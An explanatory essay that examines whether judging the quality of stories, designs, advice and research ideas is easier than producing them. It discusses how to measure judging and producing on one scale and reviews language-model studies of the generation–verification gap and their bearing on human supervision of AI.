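# Is judging quality easier than producing it? Evidence from writing, design, advice, research ideas and creative work

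## What it means for judging to be easier than producing

People commonly believe that good work is easier to recognise than to make. For example, someone who has never written a short story may know within a few pages whether one is any good, and her friends may have learned to rely on her recommendations. If she tried to write one herself, she couldn't manage even a competent but dull story of the kind she gives up on. Diners who cannot cook are in much the same position.

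Producing means making a piece of work from a brief, and judging means saying how good an existing piece is, whether by choosing between two, ranking several, giving a score or pointing out flaws. Judging is plainly easier when an answer key exists, since anyone with the key can mark the exam. It is much less obvious that judging is easier in open-ended domains such as stories, designs, advice and research ideas, where many answers are acceptable and no agreed test settles which one is right. Editors, employers and grant committees act every day on the belief that it is, and so do some of the people who plan to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

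### Four claims in one word

"Easier" can stand for at least four claims:

- The time claim: judging a piece takes less time than making it.
- The skill claim: judging takes less training or talent, so people who cannot produce can still judge.
- The accuracy claim: one and the same person does better at judging than at producing.
- The reach claim: a person can correctly rank pieces that are all better than anything she could make.

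Judging a short story almost always takes less time than writing it, but that speed is of little use unless the judgements are good. A 5,000-word story takes about twenty minutes to read and may have taken its author a month. But a reader with no judgement can read it just as quickly, and tossing a coin to choose between two stories is faster still. When the judgements are good, the speed lets one editor deal with hundreds of submissions.

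The skill claim is a comparison between different people, and whether it is true depends on how fine a distinction the judge has to draw. Anyone who can read can tell a finished story from one that stops halfway. But choosing between the two finalists in a story competition may take someone who has read thousands of stories, and possibly someone who has written some.

The accuracy claim is about a single person, so it can fail where the skill claim holds. Imagine an author of excellent stories who always sends magazines the weakest of her drafts, while friends with no gift for writing spot the best one straight away. Her friends support the skill claim, because they can judge stories without being able to write them. The accuracy claim fails for the author, because she is better at producing than at judging. The accuracy claim is also hard to state, because "picks the better story eight times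 in ten" and "writes poor stories" are not amounts of the same thing. Both abilities have to be put on one stated scale before one can be subtracted from the other. The judging advantage is the amount by which a person's judging exceeds their producing on that scale.

Reach is the most demanding of the four, and it is easy to credit people with it too early. Suppose the reader writes her story and it is bad. She can rank nearly every published story above it without much discernment. It is harder to judge which of two published stories is better. She may sort amateur work dependably but find two masterpieces both wonderful and choose between them at random. Her judging would still be far ahead of her writing, so the accuracy claim would hold, but her reach would stop somewhere below the masterpieces.

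That limit matters to anyone who wants to use a judge to get better work than the judge could produce. An editor might commission ten drafts from writers more talented than she is and print the one she likes best, which researchers call best-of-N selection. If the drafts are beyond her ability to judge, picking one at random would work just as well.

### What sudoku has that a story lacks

Some of the confidence behind the belief comes from mathematics, where all four claims hold together for some problems. In Sudoku, a familiar example, the solver gets a partly filled nine-by-nine grid and must complete it so that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the solution can take an hour, because the solver may try a digit, follow its consequences, meet a contradiction ten moves later and have to go back. Checking a finished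 grid means looking through 27 groups of nine digits, which takes a few minutes.

A child who can count to nine can check a completed sudoku, and so can an adult who gave up on solving it. Easy and hard sudokus have the same 27 rows, columns and boxes, so anyone who can check an easy one can check a hard one. If two people check the same grid and disagree, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point out.

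Most computer scientists believe that a large family of problems has solutions that are quick to check but that no method can always find quickly, though nobody has proved it. In *Reasons to believe* (2006), Scott Aaronson listed ten arguments for this view, including one from ordinary life. If finding were never fundamentally harder than recognising, he wrote, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". A commenter asked whether a puzzle about graphs really captures creativity in general. The reply, evidently Aaronson's own, was that it captures any creativity whose results a computer can check rapidly, such as proving theorems, but that Mozart was "a tougher sell".

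The concession matters because the support is circular. Aaronson used the everyday experience of music to support a mathematical conjecture, and other writers cite the mathematics to support the everyday experience. A proof of the conjecture would not settle whether judging a symphony is easier than composing one, because nobody has written down the rules a symphony must satisfy.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on, and the list helps show what is missing when people judge a short story. The properties are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Stories fail on agreement, because two careful readers can differ and neither can point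 to a mistake by the other. They also take too long to check, and readers' verdicts track quality poorly, since a tired or distracted reader may reverse hers a week later. Enough readers can check many stories at once. People can also rank stories by degrees, whereas a completed sudoku grid is either right or wrong. But readers have no procedure for finding out whether their judgments of fiction are correct.

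There is often a fact about whether a piece of advice was good, but people learn it late and only in part. Someone who took a job in another city never finds out how staying would have gone. Wei gives the example of "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to say, while learning whether the diet benefits people in general would take years. If judging means finding out whether such advice is good, it takes longer than producing the advice. Judging is quicker only if it means forming an impression of how sound the advice seems, which the listener can do in seconds. Wei makes the same point about fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. In both examples, many things might be wrong and there is no short list of places to look.

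Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read code line by line. The nearest equivalent for a story is a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, but choosing those criteria requires judging what makes stories good.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

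Researchers often find that language models, the programs behind chatbots, are better at checking answers than at giving them. They call this the generation–verification gap, but they use the name for very different kinds of results. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes at least three. Its experiments concern only the factual kind, but the distinction is useful for thinking about people as well as models.

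A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A person may fail to remember a name but still pick it out of a list. A model may answer "What is the capital of France?" wrongly but still confirm that Paris is the capital. This happens in models partly because a verdict requires a single choice between true and false, while a full answer requires a series of choices, each of which can go wrong. Factual gaps are the cleanest to study because the right answer is known and an experimenter can control which sentences taught the model the fact.

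A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more computation than checking one, as in sudoku. Davidson and colleagues describe finding solutions to many such problems as "provably harder" than checking them, but this is unproven, though very widely believed. Results are again easy to measure, because a solution either satisfies the conditions or does not. Tracing a model's ability to its source is harder, since its reasoning skill seems to draw on many scattered examples.

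Their examples of the aesthetic gap are Shakespeare's prose and the Sistine Chapel, whose greatness people can recognise without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it. They add that language models have preferred stronger models' output to their own without being able to match it. They write that aesthetic work "resist[s] objective measurement", and suppose that the ability to judge it comes from even more diffuse training material than reasoning does.

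To show that someone judges short stories well, an experimenter needs to know which of two stories is better, and the only way to find out is to ask other readers or see how the stories fare with an audience. The standard of quality is independent of taste in factual and computational cases, but in aesthetic cases it consists of taste, so a high score shows that the reader agrees with the panel, which may not be the same as being right. Measuring how well the reader writes stories raises the same problem, because someone has to judge those stories too. Both halves of the comparison therefore depend on the kind of judges whose ability is in question.

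Disagreement about quality doesn't always show that someone has judged badly. If two people name different capitals for France, at least one is mistaken, but if they prefer different stories, one may have missed something or they may simply like different things. Treating each reader as the authority on her own enjoyment doesn't solve this problem, because then nobody could judge badly and the claim that judging is easier would be trivial.

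Reputation also weakens the Shakespeare example, though not the other two kinds of gap, because nearly everyone who admires Shakespeare heard that he was great before reading him. A fair test of recognition would use unsigned, unfamiliar work, and people would probably do worse on it than the example suggests. The models' preference for stronger models' output is better evidence because no famous names are involved, but the models doing the judging could have been responding to polish or length rather than quality.

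Advice doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Some of it is factual (whether two medicines interact), some has a true answer that becomes known years later, and some depends on what the person asking wants from life. A study of how well people judge advice may be measuring any of these, depending on the standard it uses.

### Why AI researchers care

People train today's language models partly by rating their answers, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation", and called this principle very general. If it holds, people with AI assistants can supervise AI systems about as capable as those assistants, even as the tasks get harder. Leike mainly had in mind alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend,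 which he hoped AI would do while humans checked the results. Other researchers dispute the principle, especially for work optimised to please the judge.

Leike's examples support different claims among the four. Sport is his clearest case, and it strongly supports both the reach claim and the skill claim, because spectators can tell who is winning and who is playing brilliantly though they could never play at that level themselves. But the rules of a sport supply a score, and sports that spectators can't follow tend not to attract them. Smartphones are closer to short stories. Buyers compare how nice a phone is to hold as well as its memory, and none of them could build one. But they can judge how much they like holding a phone much better than how long it will last.

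For academic research, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total, roughly an eightieth as long. Separate committees nevertheless agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, so the reviews carry some real signal, but less than the 77% suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, since reviewers trained in the same field may share the same blind spots.

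Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write one's own signature than to decide whether a given signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some encrypted data contains one. Food supplements are the exception most like advice. A buyer without a laboratory can only take the pills and see how she feels, and many of the products sold are poor. In a talk the following year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) accepted the exceptions but said the important question was whether the principle fails for anything people care about. He thought it held for academic research, including alignment research. He had been more cautious in the 2022 essay, where he acknowledged that his examples did not imply this. He also left open how much of the advantage remains when the judge gets no feedback from the real world, as when a reviewer must assess a program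 without running it. An editor reading a manuscript before publication also lacks that feedback, as does anyone weighing advice before taking it.

By 2026 the open-ended cases were a recognised difficulty and had a name. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "fuzzy tasks" for those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This definition includes bad judging, although a task can lack clear criteria without people's judgement of it being systematically flawed. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues had worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but had made little progress and did not really know why. He remained optimistic about automating alignment research, since many parts of it now have measurable results, but he named research taste, the sense of which questions are worth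 pursuing, as something people may not know how to evaluate reliably.

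## How to measure judging and producing on the same scale

We can compare a judge's accuracy, such as picking the better story eight times in ten, with a writer's skill if we measure both by the quality of finished stories. A panel scores the writer's stories, and the judge chooses from them without seeing the scores. If her choices score higher on average than the writer's stories overall, the difference is how much her judging added.

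### From yardstick to subtraction

The experimenter first chooses a stand-in for true quality, such as marks out of 100 from a panel. The panel then marks a set of candidates, such as four drafts that one writer made from the same brief. The average mark is the producing score, because it is what a draft picked at random would get on average. A judge who has not seen the marks picks one draft, and its mark is the judging score. If the drafts get 50, 56, 62 and 72, the average is 60, so a judge who picks the third gains 2 points and one who picks the first loses 10. One brief provides very little evidence, so the experimenter repeats this over many briefs and averages the gains and losses.

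Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, wrote this down for language models. They had a model answer the same question several times and took one answer at random, whose mark gave the generation score. They then showed the model its own answers and told it to pick the best, whose mark gave the discrimination score. With both scores averaged over all the questions, the measure is

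DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

The judging and generation scores come from the same set of answers, so they have the same possible range, and the generation score is what a guesser would earn by picking at random from those answers. Other researchers had earlier asked the model to pick a known right answer from among wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues objected that the right answer may be one the model would never give. On their own measure, the judging score minus the generation score was small or negative for most of the models they tested.

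Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the same quantity for any number of drafts. Their generative ability, G, is the expected quality of a single draft, averaged over briefs. Their self-verification ability, V(N), is the expected quality of the draft that the model itself ranks first among N of its own. A model has a generation–verification gap if

V(N) − G > 0 for some N

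The model compares its drafts in pairs and keeps the one that wins most often, which takes six comparisons for four drafts. The definition uses a score between 0 and 1 that a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gives against a rubric. The arithmetic is the same when a person chooses among other people's drafts, but the difference then compares her choosing with their writing, and she may write much better or worse than they do.

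### A mediocre judge with four drafts

To estimate the expected gain, suppose the true quality of a writer's drafts follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the drafts fall between 50 and 70. The judge scores each draft, and her scores correlate 0.3 with true quality, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

The highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the middle. The draft she likes best therefore stands about 1.03 standard deviations up on her own scale. Only three-tenths of that height carries over to true quality, because with a correlation of 0.3 a draft that she places one standard deviation higher is on average only 0.3 standard deviations better. Her gain is

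0.3 × 1.03 × 10 ≈ 3.1 points

A perfect judge would gain 10.3 points from the same four drafts. The weaker judge gains about 5.3 points from 16 drafts and 7.5 from 100, and she would need around 2,000 to match the perfect judge's gain from four.

Correlations are hard to picture, and many studies instead report how often a judge picks the better of two pieces. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, put a correlation in just those terms: draw two pieces at random and ask how likely it is that the one ranked higher on one scale is also higher on the other. When both sets of scores follow bell curves, the probability is

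1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to choosing correctly 60% of the time, and 0.5 to 67%. Readers tend to find 0.5 respectable and 67% disappointing, though they describe the same judge. The formula holds for pairs drawn at random. An experimenter who keeps only the pairs that are far apart in quality will get a higher percentage from the same judge.

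### Any judge better than chance passes

A correlation of 0.01 would give our judge a gain of 0.1 points. With enough briefs, an experimenter could show that this gain is real, and the judge would then count as having a generation–verification gap even though she is practically guessing.

Motwani and colleagues prove that with two drafts, the gap always equals the average difference in quality between two random drafts, multiplied by the judge's skill. They measure skill as how far her rate of correct choices exceeds one half, giving more weight to pairs that differ more. In the example, two random drafts differ by 11.3 points on average and the judge's skill is 0.15 out of a possible 0.5, so she gains 1.7 points. The gap is positive whenever drafts differ in quality and her weighted rate of correct choices is above one half.

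That product doesn't include the writer's ability. If the average draft rises from 60 to 90 while the spread and the judge stay the same, the gain is still 3.1 points. An excellent novelist with a slight sense of which of her drafts is better therefore passes the test as easily as a poor one. The gain measures what selection adds to the producer's average, which is useful if you plan to commission several drafts and keep one, but it doesn't show that judging is easier than producing.

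In their introduction, Motwani and colleagues describe the gap more ambitiously, as one where a model reliably identifies the better of two stories but consistently fails to write stories that good. Their definition cannot test this because the model wrote every candidate. Even the best of its four drafts is a story it can sometimes write.

### Sorting work above the judge's own level

A stricter test uses only pieces better than the judge's own. She first writes several pieces to the brief, and the panel scores them. The experimenter then gathers other people's pieces that score clearly higher than her best, pairs them up and asks her which of each pair is better. If she beats chance, her judgement extends to work she could not have produced, which is the reach claim. The experimenter can also repeat the test with pieces 10 points above her best, 20 points above, and so on, to find where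 her choices become no better than chance.

The test can easily make the judge look worse than she is, because pieces that all meet a high standard differ less in quality than pieces in general. If only drafts above 70 qualify in the example, their standard deviation shrinks from 10 points to about 4.5, and a judge whose scores correlated 0.5 with quality across the whole pool will show a correlation of about 0.25, though her ability has not changed. To find out whether she is less able to judge better work or the pieces are just too similar, the experimenter can hold the difference within pairs fixed, at 8 points for example, and check whether accuracy falls as both pieces get better. It also helps to have different panel members select the pieces and mark the pairs. Otherwise, some pieces will qualify only because the panel overrated them, and the judge will be marked wrong for correctly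 rating them lower.

Researchers who use expert panels to study creativity also limit who can judge, mostly requiring judges who know the field at least as well as the people whose work they rate. *A Scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries (2019), quotes one group's advice that judges' expertise should be "clearly higher" than that of the people who made the work. That is sensible when children make collages and artists rate them. But these studies then assume that the judges can assess the work, without testing whether they can, and the rule leaves nobody qualified to judge work better than any available expert's.

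### Four kinds of yardstick

Creativity research has the most developed version of the expert panel, the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982. Baer and McKool describe the method in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (2014). All the participants make something from the same instructions and materials. In one study, students saw a line drawing of a girl and a boy and wrote a story that included both. Experts in children's writing then rated the creativity of the stories from 1 to 5. They worked alone, without a rubric, and did not have to defend their ratings. They were asked to rate the stories against one another, using the full scale.

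Amabile's guidelines, as Cseh and Jeffries summarise them, also recommend that each judge see the pieces in a different random order. For a new kind of task, judges should also rate qualities such as technical execution, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something separate. In Amabile's work on collages they did, since creativity ratings correlated 0.81 with novel use of materials and only 0.13 with technical goodness.

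Expert panels in such studies usually agree well, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right, just as it didn't for the conference reviewers. Haiying Long and Jue Wang drew the same conclusion from 84 studies that used the technique, according to the University of Kansas's *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* (2022). The studies also rarely made clear whether a high rating meant that the judge found the piece creative or just liked it. The definition of an expert is loose too. Cseh and Jeffries found studies whose experts had at least three years of coursework and others that required eight years in the profession. They also found one in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs.

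The choice of experts can change the ranking. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) describes an early study in which Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls. The artists' ratings correlated 0.65 with the art teachers' and 0.44 with the psychologists'. A judge whose ratings matched the artists' exactly would therefore have scored only 0.44 against the psychologists.

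The same panel has to rate all the candidates together. Baer and McKool stress that ratings are meaningful only within the pool that one panel rated, since a poem that stands out among mediocre ones may get a low rating among good ones. If a panel rates a writer's drafts in June and the judge's favourites in September, alongside other work, the difference between the two averages is meaningless.

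When a work is meant to please an audience, the audience's response is a natural measure of its quality. Researchers can count sales, votes or hours of reading, which reflect many more opinions than a panel could supply. These counts also depend on price, advertising, the creator's fame and what else came out that week, so a judge may predict sales well because she knows about marketing. Audiences and experts sometimes agree. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of films in which novices' ratings correlated very highly with critics', although the critics gave lower marks.

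Later outcomes are the most persuasive measure of advice, research ideas and products: whether the patient recovered, the experiment worked or the product sold. But they depend partly on luck, and they usually exist only for the options that somebody chose. A publisher could have turned down every bestseller she was offered and still have a respectable record on the books she accepted.

Using another model's judgments as the standard is inexpensive and lets researchers score thousands of pieces, which is why it is the most common approach in recent work on language models. But different models can give different verdicts on the same work. After Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write better stories, its average rubric score rose from 45.4 to 50.1 when GPT-5.2 did the grading but fell from 40.8 to 40.0 when Claude 4.5 Opus did. Both graders preferred the trained model's stories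 when comparing them directly with the old ones. The researchers also had three professional annotators compare stories from before and after the training, and the annotators preferred the later ones about 70% of the time. Without a human check like this, a study that uses a model as the standard measures agreement between models.

### How a noisy yardstick hides a good judge

Even a perfect judge will not match the yardstick exactly, because panels disagree, audiences are fickle and outcomes involve luck. A yardstick's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between the pieces rather than from chance. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the correlation one would expect between two separate panels of the same kind. Baer and McKool give 0.70 to 0.90 as typical for expert panels using the consensual assessment technique.

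If the yardstick's errors are pure chance, its scores correlate with true quality at the square root of its reliability. Any judge's observed correlation is therefore

observed r = true r × √reliability

If the measure of quality has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge's ratings will correlate with it at only 0.71, the square root of 0.5. When she picks the better of two pieces, she appears to be right 75% of the time. A reader who didn't know the reliability would conclude that she gets one choice in four wrong, when all the errors come from the measure.

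| True correlation with quality | Random pairs judged correctly | Gain from best of 4 (standard deviation 10) | Correlation observed at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 7.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9.3 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10.3 | 0.71 |

Chance errors in the panel's marks affect the gain in points less than they affect the correlation. They cancel out over many briefs, so the judge in the worked example still gains 3.1 points on average with a noisy panel, though a study needs more briefs to detect this. But the errors do distort the result when a study compares her gain with that of the draft the panel marked highest. At a reliability of 0.5, they raise the standard deviation of the marks from 10 points to about 14, so the top-marked of four drafts appears to be 14.6 points above average when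 its true advantage is only about 7.3. Measured against 14.6 points, she seems to capture 21% of the possible gain, when she really captures 30%.

Chance cannot explain every low correlation, as Kaufman and colleagues' experiment shows. They gave 205 students ten minutes to write a three-line poem on a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Adjusted to a panel of ten in each group, the reliability of the ratings was 0.804 for the poets and 0.575 for the students. A perfect judge's ratings could therefore have correlated at about 0.90 with those of ten poets, but only 0.76 with those of ten students.

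Averaging over several judges cancels much of their individual noise, and the average of the whole group of students had a reliability of 0.935. Yet it correlated only 0.216 with the poets' average, which by Dunlap's conversion means that the two groups would agree on about 57% of random pairs of poems. Correcting for noise on both sides raises the correlation only to about 0.25. As a group, the students had a stable view of which poems were creative, but it had little to do with the poets' view. Which group judged badly depends on whose ratings are taken as the standard, and Kaufman and colleagues side with the poets because the technique rests on expert opinion.

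### Comparisons that produce the wrong answer

Suppose a yardstick's scores reflect quality and length in equal parts, and longer stories in the pool are no better than short ones. A judge who can't tell good from bad and always prefers the longer story will correlate 0.71 with the yardstick, the same as a perfect judge would with a yardstick that is equal parts quality and random noise. Checking reliability wouldn't reveal the problem, because a preference for length is stable and a second panel with the same preference would agree with the first. Correcting the length-preferring judge's correlation for noise would only raise it.

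Shared bias is most likely when one model judges the work and a related model provides the scores used to check its judgments. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues left GPT-4-turbo out of the one test in which GPT-4 did the scoring. Using a scoring model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may have learned the same biases. Comparing the judge with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer piece, is an easy way to find out how much of the judge's score has nothing to do with quality.

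When candidates are too similar in quality, even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among them. If a writer's four drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 10, a perfect judge's pick beats the average draft by only about 1 point, and a study of ordinary size may well miss that difference. This happens easily with language models, which can give nearly the same answer each time. A small gain may therefore reflect similar candidates more than poor judging, so a study should report the spread of candidate quality alongside the gain.

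The opposite fault is to use wrong answers that are too easy to spot, which inflates the measured advantage of judging. Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong answers to trivia questions with right answers to other questions, so that a question about a person might have the name of a river among the options. They also multiplied or divided wrong answers to arithmetic problems by 100. The measured advantage rose, by a wide margin on the trivia questions, though the models were no better at judging than before. A test of short-story judging that mixes published fiction with schoolchildren's homework has the same fault. The candidates should resemble those the judge will face in practice.

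Studies also go wrong when they compare one group's work with another group's judgments. If professional poets write well and students judge poems badly, producing may look easier than judging, but the result may show only that professionals know more about poetry. Comparing restaurant critics with people who rarely cook makes judging look easier. The distortion varies by field, since Cseh and Jeffries report that novices and experts agree more about short stories than about poems. A test of the accuracy claim needs the same people to produce and judge work on the same briefs, with one panel marking everything. A test of the skill claim needs lay judges and should compare them with experts on the same pieces.

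## Testing whether a language model recognises its own good answers

Language models are convenient for testing the accuracy claim because one model can answer thousands of questions and then judge its own answers. This avoids comparing writers and judges who differ in skill. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2022, with conflicting results. Some found that models recognise facts they cannot yet recall. Others found that a model choosing among its own answers usually did no better than choosing at random. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to judge, and little of the evidence concerns open-ended work.

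### Does a model endorse what it wrote?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measures how often a model endorses its own answer when asked to judge it. The paper calls this generator–validator consistency, and other researchers call it generator–discriminator consistency.

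One of the six tasks is to rewrite a sentence in a given style. In the example, the produce prompt asks for a more humorous version of "The economy is bad", and the model writes a joke about lighting a fire with a dollar bill. The judge prompt then asks the same model whether the new sentence is more humorous than the old one. The naive test counts how often the model answers yes.

A model that says yes to everything gets 100% on that test. Li and colleagues avoid this in two ways, depending on the task. For arithmetic, they ask the model at random for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and count it as consistent if its later judgement of the answer matches the request. For the rewriting task, they show the model the old and new sentences as options A and B in random order and ask which is more humorous. A model that always says "True" or always picks "A" now scores about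 50%.

On the repaired test, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, the older text-davinci-003 77.0%, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. Scores varied more by task than by model. GPT-4 approved its own rewrites 94.3% of the time, but it scored only 52.0% on a task where it wrote in character (for example, as a gun-control advocate asked to praise the right to bear arms) and then had to say which character had probably written the text.

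The 94.3% figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 could judge humour, because the model chose only between a plain sentence and the same sentence rewritten as a joke, not between two jokes.

A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. One that has wrongly learned that Bruce Willis's real first name is John will give that answer and then judge it correct. The consistency score can also fall because the model judges well. In one arithmetic task, the model must change a single number in an equation so that it reaches a new total. Alpaca-30B made a correct change 44% of the time but judged such changes correctly 97% of the time. Its consistency score fell whenever it rightly rejected its own bad arithmetic, so a model that judges much better than it generates can look incoherent on this measure.

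Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent. They had it produce and judge many answers, kept only the cases where its answer and its judgement agreed, and trained it on those, without any human labels. Three rounds raised its consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure was higher than the earlier 59.9% because the model could now reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the cases instead left consistency at 63.4%. Consistency also rose, from 65.9% to 87.1%, on writing styles that the training had not covered.

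The work itself improved on some tasks but not others. The model's score for writing in character doubled, from 41.8% to 83.7%. On style rewriting, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.4% to 85.3%, but GPT-4's score for its rewrites slipped from 89.2% to 88.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that when one ability is much stronger, the cases where the two agree mostly reflect the stronger one, so only the weaker one improves. In style rewriting, judging was the weaker ability and caught up with the writing.

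### Picking, criticising and producing in 2022

A consistency rate can't be subtracted from a producing score because the two are on different scales. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already found a way to measure one model's abilities on a single scale. They trained models to write summaries that answered a question about a passage, to predict whether people would find anything to criticise in a summary, and to write the criticisms.

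The producing score was the average quality of one summary. For the judging score, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it judged less open to criticism. For the criticising score, the model wrote a criticism of each summary, people rated how valid and serious the criticisms were, and the summary whose criticism was rated less valid and serious was kept. Each method yields one summary, so all three scores measure summary quality.

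Models of every size that could do the task at all were better at judging answers than at producing them. They were also better at picking the better of two summaries than at pointing out what was wrong with the worse one, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition and on reading questions with known answers, however, the models' criticisms separated good answers from bad ones better than their verdicts did.

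That result for summaries could mean that the models detected flaws they could not describe, but Saunders and colleagues raise a more mundane explanation. The models had learned from summaries by many paid writers, some of whom made more mistakes than others. A model could mark a summary down because its style resembled a careless writer's, without detecting any flaw.

The paid labellers whose judgments served as the standard were not very reliable either. When people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, other labellers working without help found it only 27% of the time. Saunders and colleagues list "Evaluation is not always easier than generation" among the limitations of their work. Their example is the question of how to solve climate change, where checking an answer raises economic questions that are no easier to check.

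### Better than people at producing, worse at judging

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and inference. Crowd workers checked whether the models' free-form responses met the task's requirements. The models and the workers also did a multiple-choice version of each task.

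On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models was better than people at producing answers but worse at picking them, and on 7 both models were. The models therefore judged worse than one would expect of a person who wrote as well as they did. This doesn't show that they judge worse than they write, because a model could trail people at judging and still be better at judging than at writing. The human baseline also mixes two groups, because the people who wrote the datasets supplied the human answers, while crowd workers did the picking.

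Here too, wrong options that were too easy to spot made the models look better than they were. On a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

### Choosing among its own attempts

Options written by an experimenter may be nothing like the mistakes a model makes. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by having each model choose among its own answers, with the judging score minus the generation score as the result. They ran 14 models from the Phi-3, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mixtral and GPT families, all now well out of date, on four tasks:

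- GSM8K: 1,319 school mathematics problems.
- TriviaQA: 17,944 trivia questions.
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions that test whether answers are truthful as well as informative.
- MT-Bench: 160 instructions, ranging from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding, with a mark out of 10 from GPT-4 for each response.

The table shows some of the results. The number before each arrow is the score of a randomly drawn answer, and the number after it is the score of the answer the model picked. The "Instruct" and "Chat" versions have had further training to follow instructions.

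| Model | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 | 3.34 → 3.25 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 28.3 → 22.8 | 25.5 → 25.5 | 44.9 → 44.8 | 5.67 → 5.16 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 | 4.87 → 4.75 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7 → 78.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 36.8 → 37.6 | 6.32 → 6.46 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 | 8.60 → 8.79 |
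| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 | 8.44 → 8.61 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 | not run |

Jiang and colleagues report that 54 of 56 comparisons did not show that judging was better, but they skipped GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, so there were only 55 comparisons. The two that showed an advantage for judging were both on trivia, with gains of 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

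Jiang and colleagues took "judging is no better" as the default and tested whether they could reject it. A small gain on a small test will rarely be enough to do that, so it is right to say that they failed to show a gain. This matters most for MT-Bench, the only one of the four tasks with much open-ended work. Eight of the 13 models did slightly worse when they chose an answer than when they drew one at random. The other five, all four LLaMA-3 models and GPT-3.5-turbo, did slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.19 points out of 10. None of those gains was statistically significant, but a test with only 160 instructions was unlikely to detect gains of that size even if they were real. The results do rule out the large gain that the everyday belief about judging would suggest, at least for these models with GPT-4 scoring the answers.

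They also tried to help the LLaMA-2 Chat models judge better by doubling or tripling the number of worked examples in the judge prompt and, in other runs, by adding reasoning to those examples. The models still judged answers at most slightly better than they produced them, and sometimes worse.

### Was there anything to choose between?

One objection to these results is that the models' answers may have been too similar for a judge to gain much by choosing among them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives four answers to each question. If all four are always the same, even a perfect judge scores 60%. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one of the four is right on 97% of questions, so a perfect judge gains 37 points.

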